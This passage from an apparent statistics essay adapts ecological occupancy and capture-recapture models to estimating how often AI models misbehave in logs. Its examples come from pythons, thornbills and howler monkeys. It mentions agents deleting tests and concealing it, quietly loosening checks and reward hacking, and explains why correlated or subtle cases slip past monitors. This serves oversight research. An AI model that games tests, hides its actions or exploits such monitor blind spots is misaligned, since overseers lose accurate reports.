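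Suppose a team generates ten replies to each of 10,000 openings, with the values in the middle row of the table. Of the 100,000 replies, 200 contain the behavior. On average, each detector catches 120 of them, and 72 are on both lists. The two-list estimate is 120 × 120 / 72 = 200, or 0.2% of replies, which is the true rate. About 117 of the 200 openings that can lead to the behavior would have at least one confirmed case. The occupancy model estimates the number of other such openings from how often confirmed cases repeat within the same opening.

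Python surveys in Florida have the same three levels. Hunter, Oyler-McCance and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental DNA (eDNA) Sampling Improves Occurrence and Detection Estimates*, looked for Burmese python DNA in water. They took three samples at each of 21 locations and tested each sample three times. They found python DNA in 37 of the 63 samples and estimated a detection probability above 91%, so most of the other 26 samples probably contained no python DNA. They criticize earlier studies for treating every negative sample as a failed detection, when the sample may not have contained the DNA.

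Researchers can add further levels to the model. *Accounting for observation processes across multiple levels of uncertainty improves inference* used separate levels for whether a water sample contained wild pig DNA and whether the laboratory's extraction captured it. A team could also add a level for an AI log that sometimes drops entries, but would need repeated or overlapping logs to estimate how often that happens.

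### Which openings count as occupied?

In this design, ψ is the share of openings that can lead to the behavior. In the example, that share is 2%, but only 0.2% of replies contain the behavior, so reporting ψ as the rate that users experience would overstate that rate tenfold. Instead of sampling ten replies to each opening, a team that wants only the rate users experience would do better to use the same computing time to sample one reply to each of ten times as many openings, with two detectors reading each reply.

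Repeated replies can show whether the behavior is concentrated in a few openings. If a few openings produce it 30% of the time, engineers can look for what those openings have in common. If it happens rarely, and after almost any opening, there may be no such pattern.

The occupancy model assumes that each opening either can lead to the behavior or cannot, but real openings may not divide so neatly. For example, an opening with a one-in-a-million probability of producing the behavior is neither clearly occupied nor clearly empty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each query its own probability of producing a behavior, and uses the highest probabilities to forecast risks at a much larger scale.

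This can make the estimate of ψ badly wrong. Suppose 1% of openings lead to the behavior in 30% of replies, another 20% lead to it in 0.1% of replies, and the rest never do. Even with a perfect detector and ten replies per opening, a model with a single p would estimate ψ at about 1.2%, although 21% of openings can produce the behavior. As in the earlier example of two bird landscapes, the model misses many occupied sites because detection is unequal. The overall rate is much safer to estimate. It is 0.32% of replies here, and a simple average over all the replies would recover it without any assumption about how the openings differ.

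Replaying a conversation can also change the behavior. If a tool returned an error in the original conversation but works in the replay, the opening that provoked the misbehavior is no longer quite the same. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next reply, which would miss a model that deletes a test in one turn and conceals the deletion three turns later. A team could regenerate longer stretches but would then have to simulate the user as well.

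### Following customers from week to week

In the third design, the site is a user, a customer or a type of task, and each week of logs is a survey. This design fits best when a lasting condition makes the behavior possible, such as a customer's standing instructions to the model. If the sites are customers, ψ is the share of customers with such a setup, and p is the chance that a week of logs from an affected customer yields at least one confirmed case.

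That chance depends heavily on how much the customer uses the model. With n sessions a week, a rate r of misbehavior per session and a sensitivity d, it is

p = 1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ,

if sessions are independent. At a rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.6, an affected customer with 10 sessions a week has about a 6% chance of a detection in any week. One with 200 sessions has a 70% chance. A model that ignored this would treat a quiet week from a small customer as if it were as informative as a quiet week from a large one. The number of sessions should therefore go into the detection part of the model as a covariate. The butterfly study did something similar by letting detection depend on the relative length of each observer's species list.

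ψ measures how widespread the behavior is, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show how often the behavior occurs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers are affected, making ψ 10%, and every customer runs 100 sessions a week. If the behavior appears in one session a week for each affected customer, it occurs in 0.1% of all sessions. If it appears in every session those customers run, it occurs in 10% of all sessions.

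If all customers face the same small risk, dividing them into affected and unaffected makes little sense, because the affected share grows over time even though the risk stays the same. If each customer has 20 sessions a week and the risk is 0.1% per session, about 8% of customers would encounter the behavior within four weeks and 65% within a year.

The closure assumption is the main weakness of this design, because companies update their models and updates can change the rates of many behaviors, as happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For example, a four-week study might cover 1,000 customers, 100 of them affected, with each week's logs revealing half of the affected ones. If an update removes the behavior entirely after the second week, the first two weeks produce confirmed cases from 75 customers and the last two produce none. A model that assumes closure and a constant p treats the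 absence of cases in the last two weeks as missed detections, and therefore estimates that 13% of customers were affected throughout. The true share was 10% before the update and zero after it.

Letting p vary by week brings ψ back to 10%, but the repair then appears in the results as a sudden drop in p, as if the detector had failed. Two better options are to fit the model separately to each version of the AI or to use the form of the occupancy model that estimates how often sites gain and lose a species. Both require a log of which AI version handled each session, especially if customers receive an update on different days.

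ψ can stay steady even when the occupied sites change. Nichols and colleagues surveyed 47 areas for striped skunks in two seasons of the same year and estimated occupancy at about 16% in both. But a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the same areas had stayed occupied, so they analyzed the seasons separately. An AI update could likewise remove the behavior for some customers and introduce it for others without changing ψ.

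Using each customer's individual sessions as the surveys would give more data, but it could violate closure and bias the estimate. Pavlacky, Blakesley and colleagues, in *Hierarchical multi-scale occupancy estimation for monitoring wildlife populations*, warn of this problem when surveyors visit several places within one area instead of returning to the same place. A bird may be in one part of the area and not another, just as an affected customer may have many sessions in which the model behaves well.

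Ecologists also use occupancy models with more than one scale, which would suit logs grouped by customer. ψ would be the share of customers affected, θ the share of an affected customer's sessions with the behavior, and d the chance that a detector catches the behavior in one reading of a session that has it. With at least two detectors on each session, a team could estimate all three. If all customers had the same traffic, ψ × θ would be the share of all sessions with the behavior. In practice, one customer may run 10,000 sessions a week and another ten, so the team would have to weight each customer by its number of sessions to get that share.

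## The case that correction can mislead, and the replies

When a species is much harder to detect at some sites than at others, most repeat detections come from the easy sites, and the basic occupancy model usually underestimates occupancy. Ecologists have argued over whether a correction with this flaw is worth making. The same question arises with AI logs, because a model may misbehave blatantly in one session and subtly in another.

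### When half the sites are hard

Suppose a species lives at 100 of 1,000 sites, and surveyors visit every site three times. Each visit has a 50% chance of detecting the species at half of the occupied sites and a 5% chance at the other half. On average, the surveyors find the species at 44 of the 50 easy sites and 7 of the 50 hard ones. They therefore detect it at about 5.1% of all sites, although it lives at 10%.

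An analyst who doesn't know about the two kinds of site fits a single detection probability. The 51 sites average 1.62 detections each, which gives p ≈ 0.45 and an estimated occupancy of 6.1%. The correction adds back only 10 of the 49 occupied sites that the surveyors missed. The 95% interval, roughly 4.3% to 7.9%, excludes the true value.

| Number of sites with | Expected in the example | Expected under the fitted model |
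|---|---:|---:|
| No detections | 949.1 | 949.1 |
| One detection | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Two detections | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Three detections | 6.3 | 5.6 |

The analyst would probably not notice the problem. A standard goodness-of-fit test would reject the single-p model about 7% of the time, hardly more often than the 5% expected if the model were correct. Even with 10,000 sites, the test would reject the model only about 27% of the time. Ten visits per site would raise the raw share to 7.0%, but the model's estimate would still be only 7.1%.

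### Thornbills among the pines

In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) say that in ecology the chance of detecting a species normally differs between sites, usually because some sites have more animals. Surveyors are more likely to hear a bird in a wood with twenty than in a wood with one. They can't correct for this by counting the birds, because surveys that miss a species also miss individuals. At a site with no detections, the count is zero whether or not the site is empty.

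Welsh and colleagues came to this view after fitting occupancy models to their own data on two small Australian birds. Observers had surveyed 55 patches of old woodland in eight of the years from 1998 to 2009, visiting each patch twice per survey. The researchers wanted to know how the pine plantations growing up around the patches affected the birds.

For the yellow-rumped thornbill, the fitted occupancy swung between 0 and 1, rising with the age of the pines in some surveys and falling in others. The results for the brown thornbill were steadier, but its fitted detection probability tended to rise as the pines aged, even though the thickening undergrowth should have made the birds harder to detect. The researchers suspected that brown thornbills were becoming more numerous and therefore calling more.

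They then simulated surveys in which they knew the truth. When the model's assumptions held, its estimates were right on average but varied widely. In about 5% of 5,000 simulated data sets, at least one fitted probability was 0 or 1. When the researchers made the species rarer, this happened in 48% of the data sets, which suggests the model may be unreliable for rare behavior.

Their most important simulation kept occupancy the same at every site but made detection depend on unseen abundance. The average detection probability was 0.33 at sites with the youngest pines and 0.83 at those with the oldest, and it also varied within each age group. The occupancy model usually showed occupancy rising with pine age, although true occupancy was constant. An analysis that ignored missed detections showed much the same false trend.

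A short calculation explains why. Let m₁ be the average of p over the occupied sites and m₂ the average of p². With two surveys and very many sites, the raw share and the basic model's estimate are

raw share = ψ(2m₁ − m₂)

model estimate = ψ × m₁² / m₂.

The table applies these formulas to the detection probabilities that Welsh and colleagues simulated, with a separate fit for each age group.

| Age of pines | Average p | Raw share, as % of true occupancy | Model estimate, as % of true occupancy |
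|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Youngest | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| Oldest | 0.83 | 96% | 98% |

The correction helps a little in every row, but occupancy still appears to rise by about 77% from the youngest pines to the oldest. Without the correction, it appears to double. Welsh and colleagues concluded that adjusting for missed detections can be as misleading as ignoring them, that ignoring them is sometimes better, and that nobody can tell from the data which analysis is closer to the truth.

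### What the reply established

Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, including MacKenzie, who led the 2002 paper on occupancy models, repeated the simulations in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (2014). They objected that the abundance example was extreme. Among the youngest pines, a survey had less than a 5% chance of detecting the birds at more than 22% of occupied sites, and a better than 61% chance at about as many others. No model with a single detection probability p for each age of pine could account for that variation.

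The correction does much better when fewer sites are almost undetectable. Suppose the average p is still 0.33, but only about 2% of occupied sites have a p below 0.05 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4). By the formulas above, the raw share is 52% of the true occupancy, and the model's estimate is 78% of it.

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also questioned some of Welsh and colleagues' fits. In 120 of the 5,000 data sets that met the model's assumptions, those fits estimated zero occupancy at every site, even though the simulated surveyors had found the species. A correct fit can't give that result. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues never got it in their own fits, and they suspected a software problem.

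They compared the methods by mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. The next table gives its square root, a typical error in percentage points, for two visits per site.

| Simulation | Sites | Occupancy model | Ignoring missed detections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's assumptions hold | 55 | 22 | 13 |
| Model's assumptions hold | 165 | 10 | 10 |
| Detection depends on abundance | 55 | 17 | 18 |
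| Detection depends on abundance | 165 | 13 | 15 |

With 55 sites and a correct model, ignoring missed detections gave the smaller error, as Welsh and colleagues said it could. This happened because the sample was small, and the advantage had disappeared by 165 sites. In the abundance simulation, which was supposed to be the occupancy model's worst case, the model did slightly better than ignoring missed detections at both sample sizes.

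The raw share also doesn't show how large its error is. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues simulated two species, one that occupied 40% of sites and another that occupied 80% but was much harder to detect. The analysis that ignored missed detections gave almost the same results for both. They argued that an openly uncertain estimate is better than a precise but wrong one.

On bias, the formulas support them. The model's estimate minus the raw share is

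ψ(m₁ − m₂)² / m₂,

which cannot be negative. Since m₁² is never greater than m₂, the estimate can't exceed the true occupancy either. With two surveys, many sites and no false alarms, unequal detection therefore always leaves the model's estimate between the raw share and the truth. The estimate equals the raw share only if detection is certain at some occupied sites and impossible at all the others.

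Correcting for missed detections can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a species occupies 40% of sites in each of two regions. In the north, each survey has a 0.3 probability of detecting the species at any occupied site. In the south, detection is certain at half of the occupied sites and impossible at the other half. After two surveys, the species has been detected at 20.4% of northern sites and 20% of southern sites, which correctly suggests that occupancy is similar in the two regions. The occupancy model estimates 40% for the north and 20% for the south. It corrects the northern figure but leaves the southern one unchanged, so occupancy falsely appears twice as high in the north.

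Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) were not persuaded by the reply. In *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, they answered that they had offered a counterexample to the belief that occupancy models always help, and that cases where the models work don't refute the counterexample. "Counter counter examples have no standing in logic", they wrote. They agreed that ecologists shouldn't simply ignore imperfect detection.

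Guillera-Arroita and colleagues have the better case when the goal is a single estimate of occupancy from a reasonably large sample. But the basic model's interval reflects less of the uncertainty than they suggest, because it accounts for chance variation but not for unequal detection. In the example with hard and easy sites, the interval ran from 4.3% to 7.9% when true occupancy was 10%. Welsh and colleagues have the better case on trends and comparisons, where a correction can make a difference in visibility look like a difference in occupancy.

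The dispute also depends on how unequal detection usually is. *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology*, a review of published studies, gives a rough idea. In its subset of papers that estimated detection, the median lowest and highest detection probabilities for one survey were 0.29 and 0.71. If half of the occupied sites had each probability and the analyst didn't know which were which, two surveys would give a raw share of 71% of the true occupancy and a model estimate of 85%. The correction would be well worth making, though still incomplete. According to the review, these papers are not a random sample, since their researchers presumably expected detection to be a problem.

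### Modeling the differences

If unequal detection is the problem, one remedy is to put it in the model. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, did this for abundance. If a site has N animals and a survey detects each one independently with probability r, the chance of detecting at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 0.2, p is 0.2 for one animal, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten. N is unknown at every site, so Royle and Nichols assumed it followed a Poisson distribution, which results when animals are scattered at random. The model then needs only two parameters, r and the average number of animals, λ. Occupancy is the chance that a site has at least one animal, 1 − e^(−λ). Under these assumptions, the pattern of repeat detections contains information about the number of animals, even though the observers recorded only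 whether they found any.

They tested the model on five bird species that one observer had surveyed at 50 stops along a road in New Hampshire, visiting each stop 11 times. For all five, at least one version of the abundance model fitted better than the basic occupancy model. Estimated occupancy rose from 42% to about 49% for the hermit thrush but barely changed for the wood thrush.

The results depended heavily on the Poisson assumption. When Royle and Nichols tried the negative binomial distribution, which lets abundance vary more from place to place, the estimated average for the wood thrush rose from about 2 birds per stop to nearly 30, with an interval from 6 to 103. They knew enough about the species to reject that estimate, because they considered 30 impossible for a breeding songbird. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how many subtle misdeeds to expect in an AI's logs.

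Several assumptions can also fit the data equally well. Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, fitted five models to records of tree swallows, again from 50 stops with 11 visits each. The observer detected swallows at 58% of the stops. In the table, a lower misfit score (deviance) means a closer fit.

| Assumption about p | Misfit | Estimated occupancy | Standard error |
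|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same at every site | 43.7 | 59% | 5 points |
| Poisson abundance | 19.6 | 64% | 5 points |
| Two classes of site | 8.8 | 67% | 7 points |
| Bell curve on the log-odds scale | 9.7 | 78% | 13 points |
| Beta distribution | 9.8 | 92% | 29 points |

The data clearly rule out a single p, but they are almost no help in choosing among the last three models, whose estimates run from 67% to 92%. An analyst who tried only the two-class model would report a fairly small standard error without knowing that other models give different estimates.

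Surveying more sites would not necessarily help. In the example with easy and hard sites, the three populations below give the same probability for each possible result of three surveys, apart from rounding.

| Easier occupied sites | Harder occupied sites | Total occupancy |
|---|---|---:|
| 4.2% of all sites, p = 0.52 | 2.7% of all sites, p = 0.20 | 6.9% |
| 5.0% of all sites, p = 0.50 | 5.0% of all sites, p = 0.05 | 10.0% |
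| 5.1% of all sites, p = 0.50 | 21.1% of all sites, p = 0.01 | 26.2% |

Surveying a million sites would not distinguish an occupancy of 7% from one of 26%. Occupancy is therefore not identifiable from these surveys unless the analyst knows more about p. A fourth survey would separate these three populations, but other mixtures of easy and hard sites could still match each of them. Royle's general rule is that, with T surveys, two distributions of p can produce identical data with different occupancies if their averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵀ are all in the same proportion.

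Royle extended a result about animal counts from *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003), which showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same captures from populations of very different sizes. In an example from *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), researchers catch 100 different animals over five capture occasions. Two common assumptions about the detection probability p predict almost exactly the same numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on, but one implies that 83 animals were never caught and the other implies 156.

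Link showed that the problem remains even if the estimate excludes animals that are practically impossible to catch. In another example, every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture over six occasions, but two different distributions of p still produce identical data. For every 100 animals caught, one distribution implies 15 uncaught animals and the other implies 22.

Statisticians have disputed how widely this result applies. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, recounts that others found conditions under which the data determine the population size within one family of distributions, and that Link then found that the ambiguity remains between families. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that using the complete likelihood, instead of one conditional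 on the animals caught, can overcome the problem. That would not help with the three populations in the table, because the complete likelihood of an occupancy model already includes the sites with no detections and is the same for all three.

Royle found that the competing estimates came much closer together when detection was easier and less variable. In one theoretical example with a true occupancy of 75%, the closest-fitting alternative models gave estimates from 51% to 91%. When Royle raised the typical detection probability, p, from about 0.12 to 0.27 and halved its spread on the log-odds scale, the range narrowed to between 69% and 79%. Royle therefore advises researchers to deal with unequal detection when they design a survey, rather than rely on a complex model to correct for it afterwards.

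### Why the detection part matters most

Errors in the occupancy and detection parts of the model do not have the same consequences. Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022), in *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, proved that ignoring differences in detection makes the estimated occupancy too low, however many sites there are. They worked mainly with counts of detections at each site, where μ is the average expected count at occupied sites and σ² is how much that expected count varies between them. The estimate then tends toward approximately ρψ, where

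ρ = 1 / [1 + 0.5σ² / (e^μ − 1 − μ)].

With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the estimate is about 74% of the true occupancy. With μ = 3 and the same σ², it is about 98%, because surveys rarely miss a site where the expected number of detections is three.

Ignoring differences in occupancy between sites is often harmless. A model that wrongly assumes equal occupancy everywhere still estimates average occupancy correctly in large samples, provided it describes detection correctly and detection is unrelated to where the species lives. The model overestimates the average if the species is more common where it is easier to detect, and underestimates it if the species is more common where it is harder to detect.

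Hwang and colleagues propose an estimator that avoids modeling occupancy. It counts each site with a detection as one divided by the chance of detecting the species at such a site, then divides the total by the number of sites. A site where surveys had an 80% chance of success counts as 1.25 occupied sites, and one where they had a 10% chance counts as 10. The result is right on average if the estimated chances are correct. The method cannot account for sites where detection is impossible, because they never enter the sum.

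### Subtle cases in AI logs

The amount of evidence in an AI session corresponds to abundance. An agent that deletes a dozen tests leaves many traces, while one that loosens a single check leaves one. If a detector has a 20% chance of noticing each trace, independently of the others, its chance of flagging the session is 93% with twelve traces and 20% with one. The chance of detection is therefore likely to vary widely between sessions, even for a single detector looking for a single behavior.

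The two-detector estimate has the same weakness. In the earlier example, detectors A and B flagged 60 and 50 cases, with 30 in common, which gave an estimated total of 100. If there are another 100 cases too subtle for either detector to catch, the true number is 200, but the estimate and its interval stay the same because the lists do not change.

If the subtle cases are only hard to see, the estimate recovers some of them. Suppose each detector independently catches 10% of them. The lists grow to 70 and 60 cases, with 31 in common, and the estimated total rises to about 135. In general, for large numbers of cases,

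estimated total ≈ true total × (a × b) / c,

where a and b are the detectors' average sensitivities and c is the share of cases that both catch. Shared misses make c larger than a × b, and specialization makes it smaller, so the estimate can be too low or too high. A total from two different detectors is therefore not always a lower limit, unlike the large-sample estimate from repeated surveys by one method.

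Detectors built from similar language models are more likely to miss the same cases. In the 2026 comparison of rubric judges described earlier, language models repeated 87% of another model's confident errors. Those errors were in applying a grading rubric, so the rate may be different for misbehavior in logs. But suppose the proportion is about the same, so that B misses 35 of the 40 cases that A misses, and B still catches 50 of the 100 cases overall. The two lists then share 45 cases and together contain 65. The formula gives an estimated total of 67, which accounts for only 2 of the 35 cases that both detectors missed.

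Adding a third or fourth judge from the same family would not solve this. The judges could agree closely, and the analyst could mistake their agreement for high sensitivity. The detectors need to differ in the evidence they use, as with the language model and the file-comparison script suggested earlier. Even then, some cases may leave no trace in either kind of evidence.

Correction is also harder when models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, so p may fall from one model to the next. Whether a new fit can correct for this depends on how p falls.

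Suppose the old model misbehaved in 100 sessions and the new one misbehaves in 150. If all of the new model's cases are equally hard to see, and A and B now catch 30% and 25% of them, their lists will contain about 45 and 38 cases with 11 in common, which gives a correct estimate of about 150. But if 50 of the new model's cases are as visible as before and the other 100 are invisible, the lists will contain 30 and 25 cases with 15 in common. The corrected estimate will then be 50, half what it was for the old model, even though misbehavior has risen by half.

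An analyst can't distinguish that fall from a real improvement using repeated detection alone, and also needs some cases that are known independently of the detectors. Welsh and colleagues describe field experiments in which researchers played recorded bird calls through speakers, so they knew how many calls an observer could have heard. An AI company could similarly insert known misbehavior, from blatant to subtle, into copies of real sessions and measure how often its detectors catch each kind.

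Suppose a detector catches 80% of planted blatant misbehavior and 10% of planted subtle misbehavior, and people confirm 60 blatant and 5 subtle cases in real logs. Hwang and colleagues' weighting gives an estimate of 75 blatant and 50 subtle cases, or 125 in total. The subtle estimate is fragile because one more confirmed case would add 10 to it. It also assumes that planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Welsh and colleagues have the same reservation about the speakers, since the number of calls isn't the same as the number of birds.

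Cases that people have already found can also be used to estimate how often a detector misses, but they are probably easier to detect than average. AISI used examples of cheating by AI models that its staff had identified manually to estimate how often its monitor misses cheating. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because, as with the employee reports at OpenAI, the staff may have overlooked the same subtle cases as the monitor.

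Allowing for hard cases also makes false alarms more troublesome. If a detector flags a session in only one of three readings, the session may contain subtle misbehavior or none at all. Miller et al. (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, point out that Royle and Link's model for false detections cannot distinguish differences in how easily surveys detect a species at occupied sites from false detections at empty ones.

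## Can false alarms be modelled, or must people check them?

Reading each session several times reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose the detector from the million-session example, with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.999, reads every session five times and makes independent errors each time. It flags about 990 of the 1,000 real cases at least once, up from 600 after one reading. It also flags about 5,000 sessions without the behavior, up from 999. The share of flagged sessions that are real cases therefore falls from 37.5% to 17%.

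The standard occupancy model makes the prevalence estimate worse, because it assumes that every flag is correct and that any unflagged readings of the same session are misses. It estimates p at about 0.15 and prevalence at 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. The uncorrected flagged rate from a single reading, 0.16%, is much closer.

Human observers make false detections too. Miller et al. cite controlled studies in which researchers broadcast recorded bird and frog calls, and even highly trained observers sometimes reported species that weren't there.

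### A detection probability for empty sites

Royle and Link deal with this by giving unoccupied sites a detection probability of their own. Write p₁₁ for the chance that one survey of an occupied site records the species, and p₁₀ for the chance that one survey of an unoccupied site does. For AI logs these are the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. A particular history with y flags in T readings then has probability

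ψ × p₁₁ʸ(1 − p₁₁)ᵀ⁻ʸ + (1 − ψ) × p₁₀ʸ(1 − p₁₀)ᵀ⁻ʸ.

The first term covers occupied sites and the second covers empty ones. Setting p₁₀ to zero gives the standard model again. In the example, five independent readings would produce these counts:

| Flags in five readings | Real cases | Innocent sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 994,015 |
| One | 77 | 4,975 |
| Two | 230 | 10 |
| Three or more | 683 | 0 |

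Sessions with the behavior usually get several flags, while sessions without it almost never get more than one. The model can use this difference to estimate the prevalence (ψ), the detection rate (p₁₁) and the false-alarm rate (p₁₀) without anyone reading the sessions. It estimates a prevalence of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.09% to 0.11%.

### Two answers that fit equally well

However, swapping p₁₁ with p₁₀ and ψ with 1 − ψ in the formula exchanges its two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. The data above therefore fit a prevalence of 0.1% with a good detector exactly as well as a prevalence of 99.9% with a detector that flags 0.1% of real cases and 60% of innocent sessions, and collecting more data cannot show which is correct.

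The usual solution is to assume that the detector flags real cases more often than innocent ones (p₁₁ > p₁₀). This assumption is mild for any detector worth using, and it rules out the absurd answer but leaves other problems unsolved.

One problem is having too few readings. Two readings by the same detector give only two independent numbers, the share of sessions with one flag and the share with two, but the model has three unknowns. With two readings in the example, any prevalence from 0.036% to 0.71% would fit the expected counts perfectly, and all of those solutions satisfy the constraint. Estimating the three unknowns requires at least three readings. Three different detectors, each with its own sensitivity and false alarm rate, give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so no number is left over to check whether their errors are independent.

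A worse problem is that the model sorts sessions by how often the detector flags them, and the group with more flags may include innocent sessions. Suppose a user approved a test's deletion in an earlier conversation that the log doesn't include. The session looks like misbehavior every time a detector reads it. If 500 innocent sessions are like this, and each reading flags them 60% of the time, their flags follow the same pattern as those of real cases. The model would estimate a prevalence of 0.15%, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value of 0.1%. The detector's overall specificity could still be 0.999 if it raised slightly fewer false alarms on other sessions.

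Language-model judges often share each other's errors, so repeated false alarms are likely. Unequal detection causes the opposite mistake, because the statistical model may put subtle cases that get few flags in the group without the behavior. Ferguson, Conroy and Hepinstall-Cymerman (2015), in *Occupancy models for data with false positive and false negative errors*, say the main challenge in analyzing such data is separating the two kinds of error while allowing for realistic variation between sites.

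### Making some detections certain

Miller et al. add detections that cannot be false. In one version of their model, each survey has three possible results, and b is the chance that a true detection is certain:

| Result of one survey | Occupied site | Unoccupied site |
|---|---:|---:|
| No detection | 1 − p₁₁ | 1 − p₁₀ |
| Uncertain detection | p₁₁(1 − b) | p₁₀ |
| Certain detection | p₁₁ × b | 0 |

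A site with even one certain detection must be occupied, so the analyst no longer needs to assume which of the two groups is the occupied one. A second version combines two survey methods, one that can raise false alarms and one that can only miss the species. The second method might be a person who checks some of the material. If that person confirms the species at a site, the site must be occupied, but if they find nothing, it could still be occupied.

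Miller et al. tried their approach on three frog species. For two of them, the data supported models that allowed for misidentification better than models that did not, and the paper reports that the two kinds of model could give substantially different occupancy estimates.

For AI logs, a certain detection would be a flag that a person has confirmed against the written rule for what counts. The model assumes b is the same for every true detection, but reviewers may confirm blatant cases much more readily than subtle ones. Which flags they check also matters, as the monkey recordings below show.

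Chambert, Miller and Nichols (2015), in *Modeling false positive detections in species occurrence data under different study designs*, describe three models that use different kinds of extra data. One uses calibration data, which are sessions whose true state is already known. The analyst runs the detector on sessions labeled as real cases or as innocent, then fits those results together with the results from unlabeled sessions. The labeled data help determine p₁₁ and p₁₀, and given those values, the unlabeled data determine ψ.

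This resembles the Rogan–Gladen correction and has the same weakness when the behavior is rare. A random sample of 10,000 innocent sessions would contain only about five that look suspicious on every reading. That might be enough to show that such sessions exist, but not to estimate their frequency accurately. Finding 100 of them would take about 200,000 labels.

### Using what is already known

Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez (2025), in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, suggest using existing knowledge about the detector when no error-free data are available. Their model separates detection, when an animal leaves a sign such as a photograph, from identification, when a person or program recognizes the species. They express what is known about identification as a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each error rate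 was before the survey.

One simulation study tested priors with different amounts of information, from none to accurate measurements of how well identification works. Some were based only on generally accepted assumptions. Using information about identification reduced the bias in the estimates compared with a default prior.

A vague prior would help much less with rare AI behavior. Knowing that a detector is usually right about innocent sessions might only limit its false alarm rate to below 50%. Testing the detector on 10,000 labeled innocent sessions constrains that rate far more, yet in the million-session example it still left a prevalence interval of about zero to 0.21%.

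A prior therefore saves new labeling only if somebody has already done enough of it on similar traffic.

### Modeling the score

Most automatic detectors produce a score before anyone turns it into a yes or no. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), a language model reads a transcript and rates the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. Turning 51 and 99 into the same "yes" loses information about which flag is more likely to be real.

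Rhinehart, Turek and Kitzes built an occupancy model in 2022 that keeps each sound clip's score. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each clip either contains the species or doesn't, and the scores in each group follow their own bell curve. Occupied sites have both kinds of clip, while empty sites have only clips without the species. The model estimates the two curves, the share of clips with the species at occupied sites, and the share of sites that are occupied.

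A classifier for howler monkeys gave log-odds scores that averaged 2.6 (standard deviation 2.3) for clips with monkeys and −2.2 (standard deviation 1.1) for clips without. If both sets of scores follow normal curves, a score of 1 is about 26 times as likely to come from a clip with monkeys as from one without, and a score of 2 is nearly 700 times as likely. If one clip in 1,000 had monkeys, a clip scoring 1 would have a 2.5% chance of containing them, and a clip scoring 2 would have about a 40% chance.

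Those figures depend on the far end of the curve for empty clips, where there is little data to check its shape. A cutoff of 0.77 corresponds to about 1.2 on the log-odds scale, and the bell curve puts 0.1% of empty clips above it. A curve with the same average and spread but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) puts about 0.5% there. In a million sessions, that would mean roughly 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. A language model asked for a number from 0 to 100 may also tend to give round or extreme numbers, which a bell curve would fit badly. Score models therefore still require people to label sessions, particularly high-scoring ones that don't contain the behavior.

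### Howler monkeys in Belize

Katsis and colleagues compared these approaches on one set of recordings. They had placed recorders in the forests of Belize to listen for hunters' gunshots, but the howls of Yucatán black howler monkeys kept triggering the recorders. They analysed recordings made between 4 and 7 in the morning at 58 sites over 28 days. A neural network gave each four-second clip a score from 0 to 1.

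There were more than 200 hours of recordings, too many to listen to in full, so the researchers checked over 4,000 clips, choosing some at random or by schedule and others for their high scores. They confirmed monkeys at 32 sites (55%) and judged each method by how close it came to that figure.

| Method | Estimated occupancy | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Standard model, people check:** | | |
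| Highest-scoring clip on each of ten days | 57% | 39–73% |
| All clips scoring above 0.77 on those days | 54% | 37–70% |
| Scheduled clips on ten days | 51% | 27–75% |
| Random clips on ten days | 26% | 9–54% |
| **Models that allow false alarms:** | | |
| Royle–Link, no checking | 56% | 42–69% |
| Miller, two methods, with top clips checked | 58% | 45–71% |
| Miller, certain and uncertain detections, with top clips checked | 68% | 52–81% |
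| Number of flags per day, no checking | 30% | 19–42% |
| Rhinehart scores, no checking | 72% | 60–83% |
| Rhinehart scores, top clips checked | 53% | 39–66% |
| Rhinehart scores, random clips checked | 61% | 48–73% |
| Kéry and Royle scores, no checking | 91% | 82–97% |

Several methods came within three points of 55%, and with only 58 sites the differences between them mean little. The Royle–Link model did well without any checking, but its success depended on the threshold for calling a clip a detection. Its estimates stayed within 14 points of the reference when the threshold was above 0.25, but were off by as much as 45 points, usually too high, when it was lower.

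A low threshold does this much damage partly because each day contains many clips. If 1% of empty clips raised a false alarm and a site had 100 clips a day, an empty site would have at least one false detection on about 63% of days, making it hard to distinguish from an occupied one. A long AI session would have the same problem if a judge scored each message separately and one flagged message were enough to flag the session.

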